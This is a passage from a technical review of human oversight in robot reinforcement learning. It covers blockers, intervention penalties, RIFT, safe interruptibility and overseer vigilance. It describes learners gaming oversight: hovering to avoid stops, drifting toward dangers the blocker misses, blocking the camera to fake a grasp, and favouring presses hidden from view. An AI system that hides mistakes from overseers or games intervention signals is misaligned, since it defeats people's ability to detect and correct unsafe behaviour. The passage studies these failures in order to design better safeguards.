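$$\text{risk}(\hat\pi) \le \text{risk}_0 + \frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta}{p}$$

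$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \Big(p + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P_{\text{block}} + \Delta$$

Risk means the discounted probability of a violation, and risk₀ is the backup policy's estimated risk at the start of an attempt. σ allows for errors that make the risk estimate too low. V\* is the return of the best safe policy, and P_block is the discounted probability that this policy would trigger the blocker. The robot won't learn the best way of doing the task if the blocker forbids it.

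The proof assumes little about the world except that the designers know which states are unsafe and that entering one ends the attempt without further reward. But the bound is useful only if σ, η and the learner's shortfall in return are very small. With γ at 0.99, σ and η must sum to less than 0.0001 to add less than one percentage point to the bound on risk. If rewards are between 0 and 1, returns can again reach 100, so a learner that falls short of the best return by only 0.5 has done very well. Yet with a penalty of 1, that shortfall can add up to 50 percentage points to the bound.

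A penalty of 10 would reduce this to 5 points and barely change the bound on lost return, raising the factor in front of P_block from 101 to 110. In practice, a larger penalty could also make the learner's problem harder and increase Δ.

The guarantee also depends on the robot always having a permitted action. If every action in some state triggers the blocker, the best policy under the modified reward may still enter that state, because the reward earned on the way can outweigh the penalty. In one experiment, a simulated running robot earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With a blocker based on a simple prediction of the height after the next action, the robot committed no violations during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the blocker. They think the blocker sometimes left the robot no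 permitted action. With blockers that simulated several steps ahead, the finished policies were safe.

The absence of accidents during training can therefore be due entirely to the blocker. Testing the policy without the blocker would show whether it has learned to avoid accidents on its own, but that test is dangerous on a real robot. Counting how often the trained policy still triggers the blocker, as Saunders and colleagues did in Pong, is safer and gives some of the same information.

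SAILR had far fewer violations during training than the methods Wagener and colleagues compared it with, including a learned filter that errs towards overestimating risk. All the tests were simulated. Most versions of SAILR also had the advantage of a model of how the robot moves, which would be hard to obtain for a robot arm pushing a loose cable into a slot.

### An agent that takes over most interventions

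Recent systems for robot arms try to relieve the overseer of routine help. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, added an automatic helper to HIL-SERL in June 2026. A network trained on earlier successes and failures estimates the robot's progress V, from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. Another network predicts a score for how badly progress has stalled over the last eight steps:

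$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\big(0.005 - (V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big)$$

The helper steps in when σ(R̂_t) ≥ 0.5, where R̂_t is the predicted score and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this means the helper steps in when the predicted score is zero or more, which happens when the average gain in V, weighted towards recent steps, is at most 0.005 per step. In the two attempts that Deng and colleagues illustrate, inserting a memory module took 42 steps and folding a towel took 95, so the helper would step in when progress slowed to about a fifth of its average pace for the module and about half for the towel.

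The helper then searches its memory for a similar past situation, picks a higher-value state that the robot reached afterwards, and moves the arm towards it. On five real tasks, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3% with HIL-SERL to 14.6%, a reduction of 57%. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, which Deng and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 8.6%. With 100 test attempts behind each success figure, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about one time in five, so the reduction in human work is the firmer result.

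A comparison in *UniIntervene++*, an October 2026 paper from the same research group, supports this reading. On a partly different set of tasks, the older helper and HIL-SERL both averaged 83.67% success, but the older helper again needed much less human control, 18.8% of steps against 54.0% for HIL-SERL.

The newer system learns when to help while the robot trains. Every so often, it chooses who controls the arm next:

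$$\omega = \arg\max_{\omega\ \text{available}} Q(x,\omega)$$

The state x contains the current scene and the results of recent choices. The candidates ω are the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a program that combines prepared movements with estimated object positions. The value Q comes from the task reward minus small penalties for using help and for taking a long time. At intervals, the system makes the robot work alone, because constant help would hide any improvement in its own policy.

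*UniIntervene++* reports 89.67% success with a person in control for only 0.77% of steps. But some form of intervention, mostly automated, was active for 56% of steps, about as much as under HIL-SERL. The robot did become more independent on a ring-transfer task, where the share of time its own policy was in control rose from 36% to 91% during training.

Some of the human work also shifted to preparation, which the intervention rate doesn't count. Someone has to prepare the program of movements, including a way to locate the objects. When the researchers removed this program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. The rate also depends on the operator and the conditions. On the whiteboard task, which is in both studies, a person controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps in the June results and 63.1% in the October results.

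Neither helper detects danger directly. Deng and colleagues designed theirs for attempts that are safe but making no progress, and their training labels come from stretches where estimated progress falls or levels off. This covers many interventions, since people often step in when a robot stalls. But a fast, crooked press may look like good progress until the connector hits the edge. Both systems keep a person ready to take over when something unsafe happens, so the 0.77% covers only the time the person had control and excludes the time someone had to watch.

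### When the model replaces the overseer

A model of the overseer learns from situations that earlier versions of the robot encountered. As the policy changes, the robot reaches new situations, where danger may look different or be hard to see. Deng and colleagues also tested a network that predicted failures from camera images. It scored 0.33 for inserting a memory module and 0.25 for folding a towel, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. They explain that a near miss looks much like a properly seated module.

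Learning makes such gaps worse. Suppose a blocker catches 99% of dangerous presses early in training. The robot is penalised for these and gradually stops making them. The remaining 1% bring no penalty, and any that seat the plug quickly receive the full success reward. The policy then shifts towards the presses that the blocker misses, so the blocker no longer catches 99% of the dangerous presses the robot makes. The Road Runner player found its corner in the same way. An overseer who saw a bent pin could correct the labels, but a system without an overseer would store the press as a success.

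Systems that share a component can all miss the same danger. The agent in UniIntervene++ processes images with a frozen copy of the image network that the robot's policy uses. If that network discards a small detail, such as the angle of a pin, neither the policy nor the agent can respond to it.

It is also hard to show in advance that a blocker is good enough. Suppose it catches every one of 120 new examples of a catastrophe, the number the Pong Blocker was trained on. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than one in a thousand would take about 3,000 examples without a miss. The mature Pong learner attempted catastrophes so rarely that a person would have to watch it for more than seven years to collect that many.

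Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back to oversee the learner again as it changes, or whenever it enters unfamiliar situations. This would save a lot of time, because nobody would need to watch a robot repeat what it already does safely. But they point out that the method for calling the person must also never miss a new danger. If it fails to call, nobody takes over, so the robot receives no penalty and the attempt is recorded as one without an intervention.

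## Why avoiding interventions does not define the task

A robot can avoid being interrupted and still fail at its task. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated spacecraft that has to land on the moon. The overseer is a program that can't steer the craft but can end the attempt with an emergency stop. In one test, it did so whenever the craft came down too fast near the ground. A learner trained with RLIF's reward, −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, avoided the stops by staying away from the ground.

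Hovering out of reach earns a return of 0, the highest this reward allows, so further training does not push the learner to land. The work is also titled *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, which refers to a geometric picture of why this happens.

### Behaviour as a pattern of visits

Suppose somebody records every state the lander passes through over many attempts, along with the action it takes there. The share of the record that falls on each pair of state and action is the policy's visitation distribution:

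$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Discounting makes early steps count for more, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For a hovering policy, most of this total comes from states high above the ground, while a diving policy has a larger share at high speeds and low altitudes.

If φ(s, a) is the probability that the overseer stops the robot for taking action a in state s, the robot's discounted intervention rate is

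$$I(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

This is a weighted average, so a robot that mixes two behaviours has an intervention rate between theirs. Suppose a lander can only hover, land gently or dive. The overseer never interrupts the first two, but diving has an intervention rate of 0.05. The three behaviours form the corners of a triangle, and the points between them represent landers that choose a behaviour at random at the start of each attempt. A lander that hovers half the time and lands half the time is midway along the edge between those two corners. Its intervention rate is 0, as it is everywhere else on that edge. An intervention penalty rules out the rest of the triangle but treats all points on the edge as equally good.

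A real task has far more possible behaviours. If the number of states and actions is finite, the visitation distributions of these behaviours form a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. A weighted average is always lowest on a face of this solid, and that face may be a corner, an edge, a flat side or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Pronovost and colleagues show that minimising interventions therefore selects all the behaviours on a face. It selects a single behaviour only if the face is a corner.

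More data can't narrow the face. The same overseer might watch a second craft whose task is to hover and take photographs, and stop it for the same fast descents. Both learners would receive the same rewards for the same behaviour, so no rule that uses the interventions alone can pick landing for one craft and hovering for the other. Where a learner ends up on the face depends on other things, such as its starting weights, its random exploration and the bonus for variety. In the test with fast descents, RLIF's final policies varied a lot between training runs.

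### How much the interventions reveal

Interventions reveal more about the task when fewer behaviours avoid them all. If the overseer stops every action that isn't optimal, only optimal behaviour avoids interventions, so a robot that learns to avoid them has also learned the task. But an overseer might stop only a single bad action and allow everything else. On a six-by-six grid with four possible moves in each cell, forbidding one move in one cell leaves at least three quarters of all fixed policies free of interventions, including most of the useless ones.

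For most of their experiments, Pronovost and colleagues used an overseer between these extremes:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Q\* is the value function of a trained expert π\*, and B is how far an action's value may fall below that of the expert's action before the overseer presses the stop. The rule resembles the one in RLIF's simulations, where δ was the tolerance. Any policy that avoids stops at B = 1 also avoids them at B = 5, so a more tolerant overseer can only enlarge the set of acceptable policies. Luo and colleagues prove the same for δ in an appendix, although their lemma as worded means the opposite.

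A small change in the overseer's tolerance, B, can determine whether hovering is acceptable. Suppose a perfect landing from the current position is worth 200. With a discount factor of 0.99, hovering for one step delays the landing by a step and reduces that value by about 2, ignoring fuel. An overseer with B = 1 stops the craft, but one with B = 3 doesn't. Both overseers judge each step as if perfect flying would follow, so the one with B = 3 allows the next step of hovering too, and the craft can hover until time runs out.

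A human overseer would probably lose patience with the hovering first. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people mostly step in when progress has stalled, so their interventions would be more informative about hovering than this rule. This tendency may also help explain how RLIF could teach a real arm to insert a peg without any task reward. An overseer who steps in only for safety doesn't provide this guidance about progress.

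Ruling out behaviours helps only if the right one remains. Suppose the overseer becomes nervous and also stops some gentle landings, so that gentle landing now has an intervention rate of 0.01. Hovering is then the only behaviour with a rate of 0, so the interventions single out the wrong corner of the triangle.

### Staying close to the prior policy

The prior policy that a robot starts with may be mediocre, but it usually heads towards the goal. Pronovost and colleagues use it to choose among the behaviours that avoid interventions. Their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), maximises

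$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The first term is the intervention penalty. The second measures how far the policy's choice of actions differs from that of the prior policy π₀, and is zero when the two are the same. The weight ω sets how much this second term counts. When ω is 0, only RLIF's objective remains.

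If the robot makes just one choice, the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{-\phi(a)/\omega}$$

Suppose that the prior policy hovers in 10% of attempts, lands gently in 50% and dives in 40%, and that only a dive leads to a stop. RIFT's choice then depends on ω as follows:

| Behaviour | Prior policy | ω = 100 | ω = 1 | ω close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hover | 10% | 10% | 13% | 17% |
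| Land gently | 50% | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Dive | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

A very large ω barely reduces how often the robot dives. As ω gets smaller, the dives disappear, but landing stays five times as common as hovering, as it was in the prior policy. When ω is exactly 0, that ratio no longer matters, and a robot that only hovers scores as well as one that only lands.

RIFT optimises this objective with an existing algorithm called residual Q-learning. The algorithm treats the prior policy as the best policy for some unknown reward, then adds the intervention penalty to that reward without having to infer it. As in RLIF, the robot collects attempts under supervision, labels each stop with −1 and updates its policy. Res-HIL also keeps a robot close to what it could already do, but it does so by learning small corrections to a frozen policy instead of adding a term to the objective.

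### What the theory guarantees

Pronovost and colleagues prove that residual Q-learning maximises RIFT's objective. The proof requires the prior policy to give every action a nonzero probability, and the bonus for variety to have the same weight ω as the pull towards the prior.

They also derive a condition under which an intervention penalty brings the robot closer to the expert. They measure the distance between the two by comparing their choices of action in the states that the expert visits. A small penalty reduces this distance if

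$$\sum_{s,a}\phi(s,a)\big(\mu^{\pi}(s,a)-\mu^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big) > 0$$

The sum is the robot's intervention rate minus the rate the expert would have under the same overseer. The penalty therefore helps if the overseer would interrupt the robot more often than they would interrupt the expert. It does not help if the overseer presses the stop at random, because the robot and the expert would then have the same rate. It makes the robot worse if the overseer presses the stop whenever the craft is about to finish landing.

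The condition also shows when the guarantee stops applying. If the overseer would never interrupt the expert, the sum is the robot's intervention rate. That rate reaches zero once the robot avoids all interventions, whether the craft is landing or hovering, and the theory then no longer guarantees that the penalty will bring further improvement.

The result covers only small changes to the reward, and the penalty for a stop in the lander experiments is not small. Engine commands there run from −1 to 1, and moving an action one unit away from the prior's action carries a penalty of 0.2 per step, so one stop is penalized as much as five such steps. The theory also assumes that the overseer reacts only to the current state and action, by a rule that stays the same while the robot collects data. A late stop breaks this assumption. Pronovost and colleagues say that the theory doesn't guarantee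 that RIFT will reach the expert's policy.

### A stop should not count as the end of the world

The proofs require the robot's actions to have the same consequences with and without an overseer, but an emergency stop ends the attempt. If the critic treats the stop as a true ending, its target for the last action is only the intervention penalty, −1. RIFT's target is −1 + γV(s′), which includes the value of carrying on from the next state s′. If carrying on would be worth 5 and γ is 0.99, the first target is −1 and the second is 3.95. Treating the stop as an ending would therefore add 4.95 to the intended penalty of 1.

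Pronovost and colleagues showed how strong this effect can be by setting the intervention penalty to zero, which should have left the policy at the prior. But when a stop was treated as a true end of the episode, the lander still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. A team that thinks it has chosen a mild penalty may be training a robot to put avoiding interventions ahead of everything else.

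RIFT's target also has a weakness. If the overseer always stops the robot in a certain kind of state, the robot never experiences what comes next, so the critic has to extrapolate V(s′). A takeover is less of a problem because the person continues from that state and the critic can learn from the outcome.

### Results with late, false and missed stops

Pronovost and colleagues trained prior policies of varying skill to imitate the expert's demonstrations. RLIF and RIFT both started from the prior policy, but only RIFT kept being pulled back to it. The comparison therefore separates the effect of that pull from the benefit of a good starting policy.

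On the lander, RIFT succeeded more often than RLIF at all three intervention thresholds (B of 1, 3 and 5), and the gap was largest when the interventions were least informative. Part of this result comes from the test design, because the researchers chose the thresholds based on RLIF's performance. They also tested a simulated two-legged runner, the half cheetah. With RLIF it bounced up and down while moving forward slowly, and with RIFT it ran faster.

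Further tests made the overseer late or unreliable:

| Overseer's fault | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: none | 62% | 99% |
| 8 steps | 27% | 100% |
| 20 steps | 35% | 99% |
| 32 steps | 1% | 99% |
| 64 steps | 2% | 99% |
| Unreliable stops: none | 66% | 99% |
| False stop in 60% of attempts | 56% | 95% |
| False stop in 95% of attempts | 38% | 85% |
| False stop in 99% of attempts | 59% | 61% |
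| Misses 80% of bad steps | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of bad steps | 20% | 95% |

RLIF's results have margins of error of up to 27 percentage points, so small changes within its column mean little, but the collapse at a delay of 32 steps is clear. Delay had almost no effect on RIFT, but RIFT succeeded 99% of the time throughout, so the task may simply be easy. A harder task would better show how much delay RIFT can tolerate. The simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so the longest delay is about 1.3 seconds, whereas one of the two operators in the GAINS study sometimes varied by more than 3.3 seconds on the same video.

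False stops harmed RIFT more than missed stops because they ended attempts early, so the robot saw less of the final approach. When 99% of attempts contained a false stop, RIFT no longer had a clear advantage. In a 200-step attempt, a 2.3% chance of a false stop at each step is enough to reach that level. RLIF's original simulations interrupted 5% of acceptable actions, more than twice that rate, but the robot then regained control and could finish the attempt.

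The figures for missed stops look better than they would with a real person, because a person who hasn't noticed a problem usually misses the whole stretch of bad steps. This overseer decides independently at each step, so even if it misses 80% of bad steps, it has about an 89% chance of stopping a robot that misbehaves for ten steps in a row.

RIFT landed even with the nervous overseer. In two versions of the test with fast descents, the overseer's limit ruled out some or all of the expert's descent speeds. RLIF again avoided the ground, while RIFT landed more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy. Some craft circled back for another try when the first landing failed, which neither the expert nor the prior had done. The theory offers no guarantee here, because the expert's own landings would trigger stops. The pull towards the prior policy was apparently strong enough to keep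 the craft heading for the ground, so the penalty changed only how it descended.

### When the prior policy adds nothing

RIFT needs a prior policy that contains information the interventions lack. Pronovost and colleagues trained one prior on the intervention penalty alone. It succeeded about half the time, about as often as a demonstration-trained prior that had worked well, but RIFT gained no meaningful advantage over RLIF because this prior lacked the same information as the interventions. With a random policy as the prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF because it kept pulling the robot back towards useless actions.

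Performance stayed close to its best over a range of weights ω spanning a factor of ten to a hundred, and the best value rose as interventions became less informative. At ω = 100, far outside that range, the policy stayed near the prior and didn't improve, as in the table with the three behaviours.

Measuring the distance from the prior policy caused a practical problem. The standard network for this kind of learner squeezes its actions into the range from −1 to 1, which can make extreme actions the most probable even when the policy's usual action is moderate. Probably because of this, the half cheetah's performance collapsed even with no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues solved the problem by measuring the distance from the prior's usual action instead.

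All of the overseers were programs. Most had access to the value function of the expert whose demonstrations had trained the prior policy, so the overseer and the prior agreed on how to do the task. On a real arm, the demonstrations might show a grasp from the left while the overseer expects one from the right. RIFT would then pull the robot towards a grasp that the overseer keeps interrupting. The lander also trained for 2.5 million steps, fifty times as many as HIL-SERL needed for the USB task. At ten steps a second, an arm would have to move without a break for almost three days to take that many steps.

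### What a task reward adds

A reward for success also distinguishes landing from hovering. On GAINS's cabinet task, RLIF without this reward matched the version with it for only about 3,000 steps, or at least 60 attempts, and then got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to RLIF mainly learning to avoid interventions, with nothing to guide it to the goal.

The delay before the decline fits the geometric picture. Early on, the robot makes so many mistakes that reducing interventions also improves performance. Once interventions become rare, nearly every new step has a reward of 0, whether the arm pulls the handle or waits beside it. Nothing then keeps the policy at the useful end of the face, and further updates can move it away. Two details of the test may have worsened the decline or made the comparison less clean: the operator could intervene only five times per attempt, so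 nothing the robot did after the fifth takeover was penalized, and the version with a task reward also received penalties for safety violations.

A decline like this can go unnoticed if training ends early. Luo and colleagues trained RLIF on a real robot arm for only six or seven rounds, so their results can't show whether its performance would have declined with more training.

A task reward usually requires a classifier or a person to mark each success. It gives no guidance until the robot first succeeds, whereas a prior policy guides the robot from the first attempt. A team could use both, because the proof that residual Q-learning maximises RIFT's objective holds for any added reward. Success could then earn a bonus alongside the penalty for stops. Pronovost and colleagues didn't test this, since RIFT addresses cases where nobody can specify the true reward.

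Among the behaviours that avoid interventions, the prior policy favours whatever the robot used to do, while a discounted success reward favours the fastest way to finish, which may be right at the limit of what the overseer tolerates. Under GAINS's rewards, a hasty route can even earn more total reward than a careful one despite the penalty for an intervention, so a task reward can lead the robot to behave in ways that trigger interventions.

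Avoiding interventions also doesn't protect against dangers the overseer leaves out. In another of the lander tests, the overseer stopped the craft only when it strayed too far sideways. RIFT learned to avoid these stops and usually landed, but its remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which the overseer's rule didn't cover. A reward for landing wouldn't fix this, because a craft that couldn't land would get no reward whether it crashed or hovered.

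## What the overseer misses and what the penalty encourages

A human overseer can recognize more kinds of danger than the program that supervised the lander. But a person can also miss a danger, look away at the wrong moment or stop a harmless movement. The robot can't distinguish these cases because it records only whether somebody intervened.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose 2% of a robot's actions are unsafe. The overseer interrupts 80% of these, and also 1% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, that gives:

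| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 160, with a penalty | 40, no penalty |
| Safe action | 98, with a penalty | 9,702, no penalty |

If u is the share of actions that are unsafe, h the share of unsafe actions the overseer catches and f the share of safe actions the overseer interrupts, the intervention rate is

$$P(\text{intervene}) = u\,h + (1-u)\,f$$

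which comes to 2.58% here.

In this example, 38% of the penalties fall on safe actions. Scattered mistakes of this kind do little harm, because the average penalty is 0.01 for a safe action and 0.8 for an unsafe one. But if the same safe movement, such as a fast but well-controlled approach, worries the overseer every time, the robot learns to avoid it as if it were dangerous.

Misses also matter more when they follow a pattern. If the overseer misses one unsafe action in five at random, every kind of unsafe action still brings a penalty four times out of five, and the robot can learn to avoid them all. But if the overseer always misses the same kinds, such as presses that the gripper hides from view, those never bring a penalty. A robot that learned to avoid everything the overseer catches would still take unsafe actions on 0.4% of steps, or 200 times over the 50,000 steps of HIL-SERL's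 USB run.

The absence of an intervention is good evidence that a single action is safe, since only 40 of the 9,742 uninterrupted actions are unsafe. It is much weaker evidence that a whole attempt is safe. If unsafe actions occurred independently, about 39% of uninterrupted 120-step attempts would contain at least one. In practice, unsafe actions tend to cluster, which lowers this figure.

### Dangers the overseer can't see or doesn't stop

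Zhang and colleagues suspected that a blocked view caused RLIF's poor result at inserting a USB plug. A blocked view can also hide danger from the overseer. GAINS learned the same task, but its success rate doesn't show how many rough insertions the overseer missed.

A robot can also learn to block the overseer's view. In 2017, OpenAI described a robot that was trained to grasp an object using people's judgements of its behaviour. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. This robot learned from preferences, not interventions, but an overseer watching through one camera could be fooled in the same way.

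Even an overseer with a clear view may not act. While collecting driving data, Zhu and colleagues found that people sometimes didn't react in time. Others saw the car slowly going wrong but waited to see if it would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash. If the car does recover, the mistake goes into the data as acceptable driving.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once per recording. Novices intervened earlier than the others, while people with more experience gave the robot time to solve its own problems. An experienced overseer may therefore interrupt fewer safe actions but leave less time to stop an unsafe one. Only five participants were highly experienced, and the robot's problems were mostly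 getting stuck, so the study can't show how long experienced overseers would wait when something might break.

### Attention falls as the robot improves

Training a robot can take hours, and people are bad at watching for rare events. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on this problem. In the first major laboratory studies in the 1940s, people missed noticeably more targets after half an hour of watching. A break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging them to pay attention had no effect.

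One possible cause is that observers become less able to tell a target from everything else. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they react, and a third is that they stop looking. Researchers still disagree about how much each contributes.

An overseer who wanted stronger evidence before interrupting would catch fewer unsafe actions and raise fewer false alarms, so the intervention rate would fall even if the robot's behaviour hadn't changed. In the standard bell-curve model of detection, if an overseer goes from catching 80% of unsafe actions to catching 60%, with no loss of ability, the share of safe actions they interrupt falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Interventions in the example would drop from 258 to about 137 per 10,000 actions, making the robot seem almost twice as safe.

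Learning can make the problem worse. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1960s experiment in which people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The target appeared in 2% to 36% of the displays, and people caught a larger share of targets when targets were more common. As a robot improves, its unsafe actions become rarer, so the overseer may catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose unsafe actions fall from 2% to 1% of all actions, and the share caught falls from 80% to 60%. The overseer now interrupts 60 unsafe actions per 10,000 actions instead of 160, but still misses 40.

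Long quiet periods have a similar effect. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers checked an autopilot's decisions for about 90 minutes, with 8 to 92 seconds between decisions. They reacted more slowly after longer waits and gave no response in about 10% of trials. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary, cites research in which trained lifeguards became much less vigilant within ten minutes of continuous watching. Early in robot training, frequent takeovers probably keep the overseer more alert than this, but later the work looks more like watching the autopilot.

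Trust in the robot adds to the decline. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), which draws together earlier research, reports that people become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over as automation gets more reliable. A visible failure might restore their attention, perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people checking the work of AI agents, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the agents weren't robots. Participants also often felt very confident after missing a defect, so an overseer's confidence is weak evidence that they missed nothing.

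Automatic alerts can help with some of this. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it had detected. People found it hard to divide their attention, and mostly stepped in when the robot stopped, slowed down or returned to areas it had already explored. A learned alert system reduced their workload and increased the area the robot explored from 569 square metres to 678. But the system learned from exploration progress, so it alerts people to a robot that is stuck, not to one that is moving fast and dangerously.

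### Agents that don't learn from being stopped

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) tries to keep interruptions from affecting what a machine learns, so that the machine neither prevents interruptions nor seeks them. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, in which case it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes in is still the more important job.

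Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour:

$$\pi'(a) = \theta_t I\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a) + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi(a)$$

I indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, π_int is what the robot does when interrupted, and θ_t is the probability that the robot obeys the signal at time t. The formula has the same form as Q-OIL's mixture of the person's policy and the robot's policy.

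A policy π is safely interruptible if, whatever the interruptions are, there is some sequence of θ_t rising to 1 for which

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\big) = 0$$

Both values are measured from the situation the interrupted robot has reached at time t, assuming that nobody interrupts it again. V* is the value of the best policy. The robot may learn from a history full of interruptions, but it must end up behaving as if there will be no more.

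Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, meets this definition because its target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), uses the value of the best action in the next state, even if a person forced the robot to do something else there. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. The robot can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. Or it can move to the second state and earn 1 per step, for a total of 2, but a person may force it to take an action there that earns nothing.

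Q-learning still values the move at 2, so the robot keeps moving despite the interruptions. Sarsa, a related algorithm, computes its target from the next action taken, even if that action was forced. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving is worth less than 1.75, and the robot learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target instead uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as the critics in HIL-SERL and RLIF already do.

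The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of states and actions, and the robot must keep trying every action in every state. A person who always stopped it at the same point would prevent this, so θ_t, the probability that the robot obeys a stop signal, has to stay below 1. One schedule that works is θ_t = 1 − c/log t. With c = 1, the robot would ignore about 9% of stop signals after 50,000 steps. A smaller c reduces this, but an emergency stop on a real arm has to work every time, so the guarantee doesn't apply to one. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be safely interruptible.

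### What an intervention penalty rewards

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls a learning rule neutral if the chance of an interruption affects neither the update nor the recorded outcome of a given action in a given state. An intervention penalty deliberately breaks this condition. The same press in the same position gets a reward of −1 if the overseer takes over and 0 if they are looking elsewhere.

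There is good reason to give up neutrality when the reward is incomplete. The reward for the USB task treats bent pins no differently from a timeout, and RLIF has no reward apart from the penalty. Orseau and Armstrong, by contrast, assume that the designers have already written a correct reward, which an interruption can only distort.

The penalty also rewards hiding mistakes from the overseer, because it rewards anything that lowers the intervention rate. In the example with 10,000 actions, halving the share of unsafe actions lowers the rate from 2.58% to 1.79%. Halving the share of unsafe actions that the overseer catches has nearly the same effect, lowering the rate to 1.78%.

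Suppose the USB arm can press the connector in two equally rough ways. The overseer can see the contact in one and takes over 40% of the time. In the other, the wrist blocks the view, and the overseer takes over only 10% of the time. With the returns used earlier, 9 for success and −1 for a takeover, the visible press averages 5 and the hidden press 8. Pessimistic exploration with a quantile threshold of 0.5 widens the gap, scoring the visible press 1 and the hidden one 7. The robot can learn to favor the hidden press without understanding what the overseer can see, provided it tries both wrist angles often enough for the critic to learn the difference.

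A robot might also make people less willing to intervene. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He is afraid to brake when the car behind is too close, so that car learns to follow closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. Adam can still brake, but he doesn't dare to when there is snow on the road. The cars had no intervention penalty, and the time lost to braking was enough to teach the rear car this behavior. An intervention penalty would strengthen the incentive.

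### How much can a robot arm hide?

A robot arm on a workbench has few ways to influence its overseer. It can't talk to them or reach the stop button. Most ways of blocking their view would also interfere with the task, so a reward for success discourages them. Starting from demonstrations and staying close to them, as RIFT does, further limits the robot's opportunities to learn such behavior. Zhang and colleagues don't report a robot that learned to hide from its overseer, but they didn't test for this.

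This is a reasonable answer to the worry about hiding, but it doesn't help with dangers that the overseer misses anyway. It also becomes less convincing as the robot gains more influence over what the overseer sees or pays attention to:

- If the overseer watches through a camera on the robot's wrist, every turn of the wrist changes the view.
- If one person supervises several robots, a robot's movements can affect who gets watched. *Attune* (2026) presents a tool that helps designers learn which robot behaviours attract or release an operator's attention. A robot with an intervention penalty could find some of these behaviours by trial and error.
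- If the robot can ask for help and each resulting takeover brings a penalty, it has a reason to ask less often, including when it needs help.

Longer training also gives the robot more chances to find a blind spot, whether the overseer is a person or a trained network.

### Checks that don't depend on the overseer

A separate measure of safety can show whether fewer interventions mean fewer dangerous actions. In GAINS's simulated tasks, software counted safety violations whether or not the overseer noticed them. On a real arm, a force sensor could count dangerously hard presses. Suppose it records 50 early in training, and the overseer interrupts 40 of them. Later it records 20, and the overseer interrupts 10. The presses fell by 60%, but interventions on them fell by 75% because the share the overseer caught dropped from 80% to 50%.

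This check works best if the reward doesn't use the measurement. GAINS penalised the violations it counted, so the robot could learn to avoid detection as well as interruption. A team could use some sensors for training and keep others only for evaluation.

Automatic detectors need testing on the real machine too. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels, and networks that predict when it will fail. In simulation, the networks detected 99.3% to 100% of failures. In physical tests, the predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and often passed the warning level. If a team used a detector like this to find failures an overseer had missed, many of the apparent misses would be false alarms.

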